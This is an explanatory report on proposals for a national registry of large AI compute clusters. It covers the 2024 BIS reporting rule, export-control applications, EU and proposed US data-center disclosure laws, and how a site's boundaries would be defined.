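# What operators of large compute clusters would declare to a national registry

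## What a compute registry is and where proposals for one stand

A compute registry is a government record of the large sites that hold AI chips. The company that runs each site would declare its location, its owners, the chips and the network that joins them, the power supply, the main customers and how heavily they use the machines. The United States has no such registry. It came closest in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed that companies report their large computing clusters. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and BIS never finalized the rule.

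### Accelerators, clusters and the companies around them

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own kind, the TPU. A single accelerator can run a small model, but training a leading model takes many thousands working together, so engineers connect them with fast network links into a cluster. The cluster sits in a data center, a building with power, cooling and guards. Most data centers hold ordinary servers for e-mail, banking or video and no sizable AI cluster, while a single AI campus may hold several clusters in several buildings. A declaration would cover a site, which is the building or group of buildings at one place.

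Up to five companies can have a stake in the same cluster. Suppose a pension fund owns a field in Ohio and leases it to a property developer, which puts up the building. A finance company buys the accelerators. An operator installs the machines, keeps them running and pays the electricity bill. An AI developer then rents the whole cluster for three years. The pension fund knows little beyond the address. The finance company has the invoices and serial numbers, and only the AI developer knows in detail what the machines are computing. The operator has staff in the building and sees the electricity meter, so it is the natural company to file the declaration, but it would have to get some of the facts from the other four. This problem doesn't arise when a large technology company owns the land, the building and the accelerators, runs the site itself and is its own main customer.

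### Two measures of size

Operations per second measure how much arithmetic a cluster's accelerators could do at full speed, and megawatts measure the electric power the site needs. Operations per second better indicate what a tenant could build there, but megawatts are easier for an outsider to check because a utility installs and meters the equipment that delivers the power.

BIS drew its line for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, a one followed by twenty zeros. To turn that into chips, take the H100, the Nvidia accelerator that AI companies were buying in bulk in 2023 and 2024. At 16-bit precision, where the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits, one H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second, just under 10^15. Then

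10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

and the line falls at about 100,000 H100s. At 8-bit precision the arithmetic is coarser and twice as fast, so about 50,000 H100s reach the same total.

Both answers are defensible because the text that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) doesn't specify a numerical precision, which is a real flaw. BIS based the threshold on a cluster's theoretical maximum speed for AI training "without sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, doubling the headline speed on Nvidia's data sheets. It also told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An operator with 60,000 H100s would fall below the threshold at 16 bits, with 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and above it at 8 bits, with 1.2 × 10^20. Developers do train models at 8 bits, and the phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the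 higher figure, but an operator whose tenants all trained at 16 bits could argue for the lower one.

As chips improve, a cluster needs fewer of them to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's later Blackwell accelerators are more than twice as fast as the H100, and 40,000 to 45,000 of them exceed the threshold at 16-bit precision.

Each H100 in the same cluster draws up to 700 watts, so all 100,000 draw up to 70 megawatts. The rest of the server hardware, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 140 megawatts, at least as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes use.

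BIS also set a threshold for training runs, at 10^26 total operations. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold would take a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform that many at full speed. Real training never reaches the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40 percent of it the run would take about a month.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which directed the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, would describe how they trained the models, how they protected the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster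 would report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about the industries that support national defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by sending a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the proposed rule that followed, describes the survey as a pilot. Under the rule, a company would notify BIS by e-mail each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, and of any cluster it was acquiring or developing above 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The duty would also cover training runs and clusters that a company planned within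 the next six months, according to lawyers writing on the blog Inside Government Contracts. After each notification, BIS would send the company more detailed questions.

The scheme was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies filed, that would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. As the technology advanced, BIS expected the number of companies to grow and planned to adjust the thresholds.

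The proposal specified little of the information that a registry of clusters would need. BIS listed four topics that its follow-up questions had to address, none of them specific to clusters: training activities and their security; the ownership and protection of model weights; the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws; and other information on model safety or risks to national security. The operative text does not require a cluster's address or its total computing power, two of the three facts that the order had called for. BIS could ask about other topics, and would have had to do so to collect those facts.

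BIS also did not settle which of the five companies should file. Its wording covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A finance company that buys accelerators acquires them. The operator with the machines in its building arguably possesses them, and perhaps a tenant with an exclusive three-year lease does too. All three companies might have reported the same cluster, or each might have left the filing to the others. Read literally, the wording also excludes a company that owned its cluster before the rule took effect and bought nothing afterwards, although BIS's commentary suggests that it meant to include existing clusters.

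The duty also applied to people and companies regardless of where their machines were. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the country. A company incorporated abroad that owned accelerators in Texas directly, without an American subsidiary, does not obviously fit any of these categories, which is an odd gap for a government that wants to know what hardware is in its own country.

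The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule did not advance. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule's entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later administration could attempt a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

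### The case for and against

Supporters of a registry point out that governments do not know what computing capacity exists. BIS made this argument in the Federal Register notice, saying that officials needed to know how many American companies were developing dual-use models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told BIS that the government needed this information to prepare for threats to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, welcomed the rule as "a promising first step". Both organizations were mainly interested in the companies that develop models, however, so their support for reporting by developers only indirectly supports a list of sites.

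Different readers would want the list for different reasons. A security agency could use it to decide which sites need protection from sabotage or theft, and to spot accelerators at sites where no exporter or distributor has a record of selling them. Grid planners want to know how much of the power demand that developers announce will materialize, and when. This is a weaker reason for a registry than it sounds, because the local utility has to know a site's power needs before connecting it, and operators already report some energy data under other rules. A registry would mostly gather in one place what several offices hold separately.

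For AI oversight, a registry is valuable because it would record each company's total computing power. Several recent proposals would regulate how an AI company divides that total. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the summer of 2026, is for companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. If a company owns a million accelerators, declares 900,000 and follows the rule on those, it can use 45,000 for capabilities research. Adding the undeclared 100,000 gives it 145,000, more than three times as many. Auditors inside the company might find the missing machines, but they would have a much better chance with an independent list of sites to start from.

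In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a version of this scheme in which each company logs all its computing in GPU-hours (one accelerator running for one hour) and publishes a breakdown. They acknowledge that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

In 2024, industry complained mostly about the burden of reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told BIS that it had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, with safeguards for the data. Both groups objected to the frequency of reports, not to reporting itself. Burden would be a weak argument against any reporting, since the estimated 5,000 hours would be spread over some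 of the richest companies in the world. It would be a stronger argument if a registry required a full declaration, or if improving chips brought dozens of smaller operators above a fixed threshold.

Leaks are a more serious worry. BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such filings unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the database. A stolen address would reveal little, since anyone can photograph a building the size of several warehouses with its own substation, but the names of tenants and the exact number of accelerators at each site would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments.

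In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that thresholds based on computing power could miss strong models and burden open-source projects. Later evidence on training runs favors Omaar's view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator relying on the 2024 training threshold would not have learned of those runs. The threshold for clusters is less open to this criticism, because Kaplan still ranked compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company that trains many models below the training threshold needs a great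 deal of hardware to run experiments and serve customers.

Another open question is how the government would use the registry. BIS attached no limit, license or inspection to its reports, which it wanted so that the government could decide whether later action was necessary. Critics can fairly ask why operators should hand over sensitive facts for an unspecified purpose. Writers at the AI Futures Project give this objection some support, since they think Washington could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, and that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the requirement. Advocates can reply that a legislature needs to know how many sites fall on either side of a threshold to choose it sensibly. That justifies a census, perhaps repeated every year or two, but advocates of a standing registry with frequent updates need to identify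 a rule that it would support.

A registry's accuracy depends on what operators declare. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended that BIS open a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties so that BIS would not depend on the filing company alone.

### Proposals in late 2026

Debate over AI regulation has revived in Washington, but most of it concerns AI companies and their models, and little concerns computing sites. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. None of these is a compute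 registry. In the summary of the principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with evaluators or regulators, but would have no duty to report chips, clusters or computing power.

When Amodei discusses hardware, he focuses on China, covering export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a block on Chinese customers' remote use of data centers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies the related requests to Congress as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. A block on remote access would oblige operators to find out who their tenants are, but would not by itself require them to tell the government.

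Amodei wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, and they could learn a good deal about that company's computing power. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates its own computing power, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Both arrangements focus on AI developers, so neither would cover an operator that rents to many smaller tenants or to a foreign tenant.

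In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations. It recommended that BIS track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute, but it did not recommend a registry of clusters. Sales records would show where accelerators first went, and intelligence work could reveal undeclared sites. Advocates abroad of a halt to AI development have asked for much more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide registry as one part of a system that could stop large training runs.

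Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect a presidential veto of whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

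## What operators already report, and to whom

Governments already collect a good deal of information about large computing sites, but under two bodies of law that barely overlap. Energy laws in Europe, and similar bills before Congress, cover electricity and water. American export controls cover accelerators, networks and customers, mostly at sites abroad. None of them covers everything a registry would hold.

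### The application to import controlled chips

Companies need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced accelerators to many foreign countries. Suppliers can ship to a data center abroad without that license if it becomes a "validated end user" (VEU), a customer that BIS and other agencies have vetted in advance. BIS opened the program to data centers through a final rule in the Federal Register (2024), effective October 2, 2024. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an applicant must submit, and it is the fullest list of its kind in law. The details below come from the version in effect in June 2026.

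Applicants give a full physical address (not a post office box), every other address in the country, and the address where the chips will be used. They describe their ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military. Data centers must also disclose ties to the governments and armed forces of Macau and of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to organizations on two American restricted lists. The disclosure requirements set no ownership percentage above which an applicant must name a shareholder, and do not explicitly require applicants to identify the person at the top of a chain of companies.

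For chips, the applicant lists each item it wants to obtain, with its export classification, performance and intended use, and explains why the data center needs it. This list doesn't cover accelerators already installed, and it has no field for serial numbers or quantity. But the applicant must submit a plan stating how much computing each intended use requires, and BIS could use this to estimate the number of chips. Companies that reexport chips to an approved site must also report the quantity and value twice a year.

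In a single line of the application, applicants are asked to explain the network's "infrastructure and architecture and service providers". They could send anything from a paragraph to a set of engineering drawings. A regulator would need to ask a much more exact question to find out whether 50,000 accelerators formed one cluster or ten.

Some applicants must also list their current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. The October 2024 rule applied this requirement to every data center, but by June 2026 it covered only "national" applicants, which seek approval for a specific country. They also explain how they could prove that the chips have not left that country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a machine that answers within two milliseconds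 is at most 200 kilometers of cable away.

The rest of the application is mostly about security: guards, staff access, logging, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a letter agreeing to on-site reviews by American officials. Surprisingly for an application to run a data center, no item concerns electricity.

Operators submit all this because they want the chips and because applying carries little risk. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a refusal creates no new license requirement and does not stop the company from applying for ordinary licenses. An operator in Texas can buy accelerators without government approval, so it has no comparable reason to volunteer its customer list, and a domestic registry would have to compel it to do so.

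The program also clearly specifies who files, which BIS left open in its 2024 proposal for domestic clusters. According to the agency notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, the applicant for national status is a data center operator that owns its computing capacity. This definition would be a poor model for a registry, because it leaves out operators whose accelerators belong to a finance company or a tenant.

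The list's current legal status is less clear. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, divided data center applicants into "universal" and "national" and rewrote parts of the list. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The scheme was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

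The October 2024 rule was a separate measure, so rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule does not by itself end authorization for data centers. The January 2025 additions are more at risk of removal, because the November rule amends Part 748, which contains the list, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the October 2024 wording returned, every data center applicant would again have to list its customers, and the item on signal times would disappear.

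It is unclear whether BIS has approved any data center. The agency publishes the names of approved end users in Supplement No. 7 to the same part of the rules. Another law firm's review, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), mentions the removal of three Chinese facilities from the VEU program but no approval of a data center. They must have belonged to the program's older, general branch, since data centers in China were never eligible. The review covers only selected events through June 2026, so it is only weak evidence that BIS had approved none.

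The November rule gives operators abroad a further reason to know their customers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 at 16 bits,

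989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

so access to about 760 H100s reaches the threshold. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster that BIS would have registered in 2024.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centers and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. Companies keep that information in their own files unless someone applies for a license or BIS investigates, so the rule does not create a register of tenants. But it weakens the argument that operators cannot be expected to know who their tenants are.

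### Europe's energy registers

In the European Union, the Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 require operators to report once a year on each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. A few hundred H100s in their servers would reach that threshold. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

Operators report who owns and runs the site and which municipality it is in. They report the installed power of the computing equipment, the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment alone, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable energy. They also report the total capacity of their servers and storage and the volume of data flowing in and out. They do not list accelerators by model, describe the links between them or name customers.

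A compute regulator could use some of these figures to estimate how heavily a site uses its equipment. A site with 10 megawatts of installed computing equipment could use at most 87,600 megawatt-hours in a year. If the operator reports 52,560, the equipment ran at 60 percent of its rated power on average. This estimate is rough at best, because idle machines still draw electricity and a busy accelerator may be doing little useful work.

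The public sees much less, because the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the Union as a whole and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. A researcher can learn how much electricity the reporting data centers in Ireland use together, but not which building uses the most.

Germany went further with its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which set up a public register of data centers and covers sites from a minimum size of 300 kilowatts, lower than the Union's. The act's purpose is still to save energy, and outsiders cannot tell from the register whether a site holds accelerators or ordinary servers.

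### The American bills of 2026

The United States has no equivalent in federal law. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found in May that no binding energy standards apply specifically to the operation of private data centers. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical arm, ran a pilot survey of data centers' energy use and reported on it in 2021. The Congressional Research Service also noted that an agency generally needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before collecting such information, and that clearance takes months. A compute registry would face the same delay unless Congress exempted it.

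Members of Congress introduced at least five disclosure bills in 2026. All remain proposals, and any that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Senator Dick Durbin introduced S. 4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in March. Operators would report each year on every data center with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, enough to run about 18,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The report would cover monthly energy and water use, how any on-site power is generated, and power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Operators would also forecast their energy and water use for at least five years, and companies would have to report before building or expanding a large site.

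These reports would go to the state, or to three federal departments and agencies jointly if the state had no program. States could add their own questions, including how many accelerators a site has, but they would pass on only anonymous, aggregated figures to the federal government. If every state set up a program, the federal government would learn a region's total demand but would not receive a list of its sites, which makes S. 4213 a poor basis for a national registry.

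Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the same 25-megawatt threshold but would make far more detail public. Operators would report their peak demand, their long-term power contracts, and the share of electricity from each on-site source. They would also report the type and capacity of their backup power, the fuel stored for it, and the hours they ran on it. States could collect the filings, but the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would publish them all on their websites each year. The bill would exempt data centers that the federal government owns and operates exclusively for itself.

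Warner's bill would also let officials check the figures by requesting the same information from the electric or water utility, and a confidentiality agreement could not prevent the utility from answering. The same provision could be useful in a registry.

The wording on electricity is weaker. Operators would report the amount "contracted for or consumed" each month, and the two can differ widely. A site with a contract for a constant 100 megawatts is entitled to 72,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, but if it runs at 60 megawatts, it consumes 43,200. An operator could arguably report either figure, and a reader would not know which it had chosen.

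Warner's bill mentions accelerators only in its tax provisions, which would deny a fast tax write-off to "AI data centers" that don't meet a green-building standard. To count as an AI data center, a facility must contain at least one graphics processing unit and use at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill has no method for calculating the 20 percent. It could mean floor space, electricity or machine time. The definition of a graphics processing unit also refers to image rendering, so a facility with only Google's TPUs might not qualify as an AI data center.

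H.R. 9183, a House bill from Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would apply only to sites with AI equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would cover any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 megawatts. That is enough power for about 36,000 H100s. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the EPA each year, and the agency would publish the reports without confidential business information. Senator Ed Markey introduced a companion bill, and his 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

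Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, in late October. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that it would require operators to disclose who owns each site, its energy and water use, and any supply costs that could fall on other utility customers. They would also state whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and whether the site lay within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, home or national park. The Energy Information Administration would collect and publish the answers for both proposed and existing data centers. Edwards does not say whether operators could name only the company on the deed or would have to identify the owners behind it. If that company were a shell, its name alone would not show who ultimately owned the site.

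Hillary Scholten's H.R. 10005, the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is more modest and would have a Commerce Department official survey the resources that data centers consume.

The bills are more likely to pass in the next Congress than in this one. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, but noted that Congress might take up the same issues in 2027. With Democrats about to control the House, Broadband Breakfast called mandatory reporting an active issue for the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Barragán sits.

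### The rules side by side

The table compares the VEU application, the EU database and the four American bills with specific reporting duties. The entries for H.R. 9183 and H.R. 10950 are based on the accounts by Broadband Breakfast and Edwards. A dash means the rule, or the account of the bill, doesn't include that item.

| | VEU application | EU database | S. 4213 | S. 5054 | H.R. 9183 | H.R. 10950 |
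|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In the rules in June 2026; November changes may affect it | In force | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| **Recipient** | BIS | EU database, directly or through national governments | State, or three federal bodies | State, or Energy Department and EPA | EPA | Energy Information Administration |
| **Location** | Every address where the chips will be used | Municipality | Figures for each site, no address item | Figures for each site, zoning conditions | — | Nearby schools, hospitals, homes and parks |
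| **Ownership** | Structure, subsidiaries, joint ventures, government and military ties | Names of owner and operator | — | — | — | Owner |
| **Chips** | Type, performance and purpose | Total server and storage capacity | — | — | — | — |
| **Network** | Architecture and service providers | Data traffic in and out | — | — | — | — |
| **Power** | — | Installed power, electricity used | Monthly energy use, PUE, on-site generation, forecasts | Monthly electricity, peak demand, PUE, contracts, backup | As part of environmental impacts | Energy use and costs passed on |
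| **Tenants** | Customers (national applicants) | — | — | — | — | — |
| **Utilization** | Planned computing for each use | Only by inference from electricity | Only by inference from electricity | Only by inference from electricity | — | — |

Every measure in the table except the VEU application covers energy and water, though a compute registry would hardly need the water data. Only export controls cover customers, and they are also the only measures that cover chips and the internal network, apart from Europe's totals for server capacity and data traffic, which are too coarse to identify a cluster. Nobody collects direct measurements of how busy the accelerators are.

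Durbin's and Warner's bills would require each operator to report figures annually for every large data center it runs. Neither bill lists the address among the required items, presumably because the drafters assumed operators would include it. Regulators could fix this with a standard form that has a field for the address.

Detailed energy figures would not make up for the missing data on chips. Suppose an operator reports a peak demand of 50 megawatts and a PUE of 1.25. Dividing the demand by the PUE gives 40 megawatts for the computing equipment. The operator would file the same report whether the site held about 36,000 H100s, a smaller number of newer accelerators, or a bank's ordinary servers with no accelerators.

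An agency also couldn't get complete declarations by merging the two sets of records. The VEU program covers sites abroad and the bills cover sites in the United States, so no site would appear in both. To get a complete declaration from an American operator, the government would have to ask export-control questions of companies that aren't applying for an export license.

Warner and Vindman want the public to read what operators file. But the export rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748* keep information about license applications from the public unless the commerce secretary or the head of BIS approves its release. A registry that combined both kinds of filing would probably need a public part for location and electricity and a restricted part for chips, network and tenants.

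## Location and the boundary of a site

A declaration would begin with the site's location. This is easy to give for a single, isolated building. On a large campus, or in a building that several companies share, the operator and the government would first have to agree on what counts as one site.

### What a location entry contains

The entry would start with a street address, because inspectors and utilities work from one. A new site on farmland may not have an address yet and a campus may have several, so the operator would also give coordinates for the main gate and each building. Latitude given to four decimal places is precise to about 11 meters.

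The operator would also give the parcel number, which the county assigns to each piece of land for tax purposes. With that number an official can look up the deed and the recorded owner, which may be only the first of several layers of companies. Parcels are often much bigger than the buildings on them, so the operator would attach a map with each building's outline. It would also mark which halls, the large rooms for computing equipment, hold accelerators, so that an inspector with one day at a site of thirty halls knows which ones to visit.

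The last item is construction status, with a date for each stage: land secured, permits granted, under construction, partly operating, fully operating, and closed. The "partly operating" stage is needed because an operator can switch on the first hall while the last is still under construction.

A company address can't replace any of this, as the export rules for validated end users show. License-free shipments to these pre-approved customers must match the name and address on the government's published list, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explained. Some of those addresses specify individual buildings. In the list the Federal Register printed in October 2024, the chip designer AMD's approval in Shanghai covers Buildings 33 (Unit 1), 46, 47, 48 and 49 of one business park.

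In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let data center operators approved for a single country list either a corporate address or the physical address of the new data center, according to its notice *New BIS License Types C76* (2025). An exporter that found a corporate address on the list could not tell which building BIS had approved. BIS knew, because it requires applicants to give the address where the chips will be used. The option came with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, more than a year after the Commerce Department announced that it would. A domestic registry might offer a similar choice for its public part, but officials would need the physical address.

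### Where a site ends

Suppose a company runs three buildings on a fenced campus. Each holds 16,000 H100s and needs about 22 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling. A fourth, identical building stands across a county road and has its own grid connection. The company also rents one hall, with 4,000 H100s, in a shared data center a few miles away. That whole data center needs 30 megawatts. The company has 68,000 H100s in total, but the size of its largest site depends on how a site's boundary is defined.

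| Boundary | What the largest site includes | H100s | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | Any one of the four buildings | 16,000 | 22.4 |
| One grid connection | The three campus buildings | 48,000 | 67.2 |
| One campus, ignoring the road | All four buildings | 64,000 | 89.6 |
| Everything the company runs in the area | All four buildings and the rented hall | 68,000 | 95.2 |

If each building counted as a separate site, none of the company's own buildings would reach 25 megawatts, the threshold in two of this year's Senate bills. The company would not have to report, despite having 64,000 accelerators, but the operator of the nearby shared data center would, because that data center would reach the threshold.

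The road could also determine whether the company crosses the computing threshold BIS proposed in 2024, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. If fast network links join all four buildings, the three on campus fall just short of the threshold on their own, and adding the fourth takes the company well past it.

If a rule says only "a single location", an operator could count four buildings as one location or four, whichever suited it. Executive Order 14110 had much the same problem. It counted machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" but did not explain where one data center stops and the next begins.

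Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill contains two definitions of a data center. Its tax provisions cover a structure "or group of such structures", with no test for what makes a group. Its disclosure provisions borrow a definition from a 2007 energy law, under which a data center can be a free-standing structure or a facility inside a larger one. Under the second definition, the rented hall might count as its own data center, and at 5.6 megawatts it would be too small to report.

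Greg Landsman's *No Harm Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a proposal about who pays for grid upgrades, has the most objective test. It groups facilities "behind a single point of interconnection", the place where a site's wiring joins the grid, and covers groups with a peak demand above 50 megawatts. The utility knows exactly which buildings share a connection. The campus would qualify and the building across the road would not. That boundary is reasonable for setting electricity rates but poor for a registry, because an operator could split a site by ordering a second connection, and a site that generated all its own power might have no interconnection point.

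The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of GPU clusters, each on "a continuous campus without significant physical separation". This definition comes closest to what most people mean by a site. But Epoch gives no distance, so someone has to judge whether a county road counts as significant separation. That is fine for researchers, but it would invite lawsuits if Congress copied the definition into law. The rented hall would get its own entry because it meets Epoch's minimum for recent clusters, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

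A registry could avoid most of these disputes by using one boundary for entries and a wider one for thresholds. A site would be all the buildings that one operator runs on adjoining parcels, including parcels separated only by a road. The threshold would apply to the operator's total across all its sites, so an operator couldn't avoid it by splitting a campus on paper. Each hall would have a permanent identifier. If both the company and the operator of the shared data center declared the rented hall, officials would see the same identifier twice and count the 4,000 accelerators once. Whether distant halls can work together as one cluster is a separate question that depends on the links between them.

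A site's boundary also determines whether chips count as having moved. Under the October 2024 export rule, a data center operator may transfer chips within a country only to another of its own authorized locations. If the authorization named only the three campus buildings, moving a rack of servers to a building across the road would break its terms.

### Planned sites and local records

Epoch AI lists planned clusters beside existing ones and marks them "Planned". A government registry could do the same, but it would have to decide when a plan is firm enough to declare.

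Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, is building a data center campus in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 214,000 H100s. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), state officials signed confidentiality agreements in December 2024, a local development board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, and the state announced it in May. The first machines could be running by mid-2027. Warner's bill would require the first disclosure for a new site 180 days before the site opens. For Boyce, that would be around January 2027, two years after the first agreements and eight months after the vote.

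The *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bipartisan proposal from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would reach projects much sooner. Its main purpose is to make data centers generate their own power, but it would also require companies to disclose publicly any land they buy or lease to build or expand a data center of at least 20 megawatts. They would have to include the agreement with the seller and any related agreement with a government body. The requirement may not cover developers that hold only an option, which is a right to buy the land later at an agreed price.

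Very early entries would include many sites that are never built. Developers typically approach a town while they are still comparing locations, according to Saxena (2026) in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* If a developer declared five candidate sites for one 300-megawatt campus, the registry would show 1,500 megawatts of planned demand. Even after choosing a site, a developer may not get approval to build. In Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, county officials repeatedly voted against rezoning land for a data center that the power company Talen wanted, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The right time for a first entry seems to be when the operator buys or leases the land, provided that the operator has to update or withdraw the entry when the plan changes.

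Some of the facts are usually public by then. Counties record land sales, and a developer often needs a rezoning or building permit before work can start. Land records showed 35 data center-related developments under consideration on federal public land, 17 of them campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, put nearly everything about a $10 billion data center on the parish website, including land purchases, appraisals, water and power agreements, and the signed contract with the company.

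Registry staff could fill in much of a location entry from such records and ask the operator to correct it. The same permits, together with satellite images, could later help check a declaration. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, few of which disclose as much as West Feliciana, and a deed doesn't show which halls hold accelerators.

Hillary Scholten's bill for an annual survey of data centers would have the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency publish the results on an interactive map and identify data centers that gave incomplete answers, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Critics object that any such list could help an attacker choose a target, and the usual reply is to restrict access to the exact locations.

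### Code names and nondisclosure agreements

Residents of Boyce heard rumors of a project in late 2025 but could not find out what it was. Nondisclosure agreements called it "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel" and prohibited the release of information to the public. The parish assessor, who values local property for tax, had signed them, as had every member of the development board and at least five state senators.

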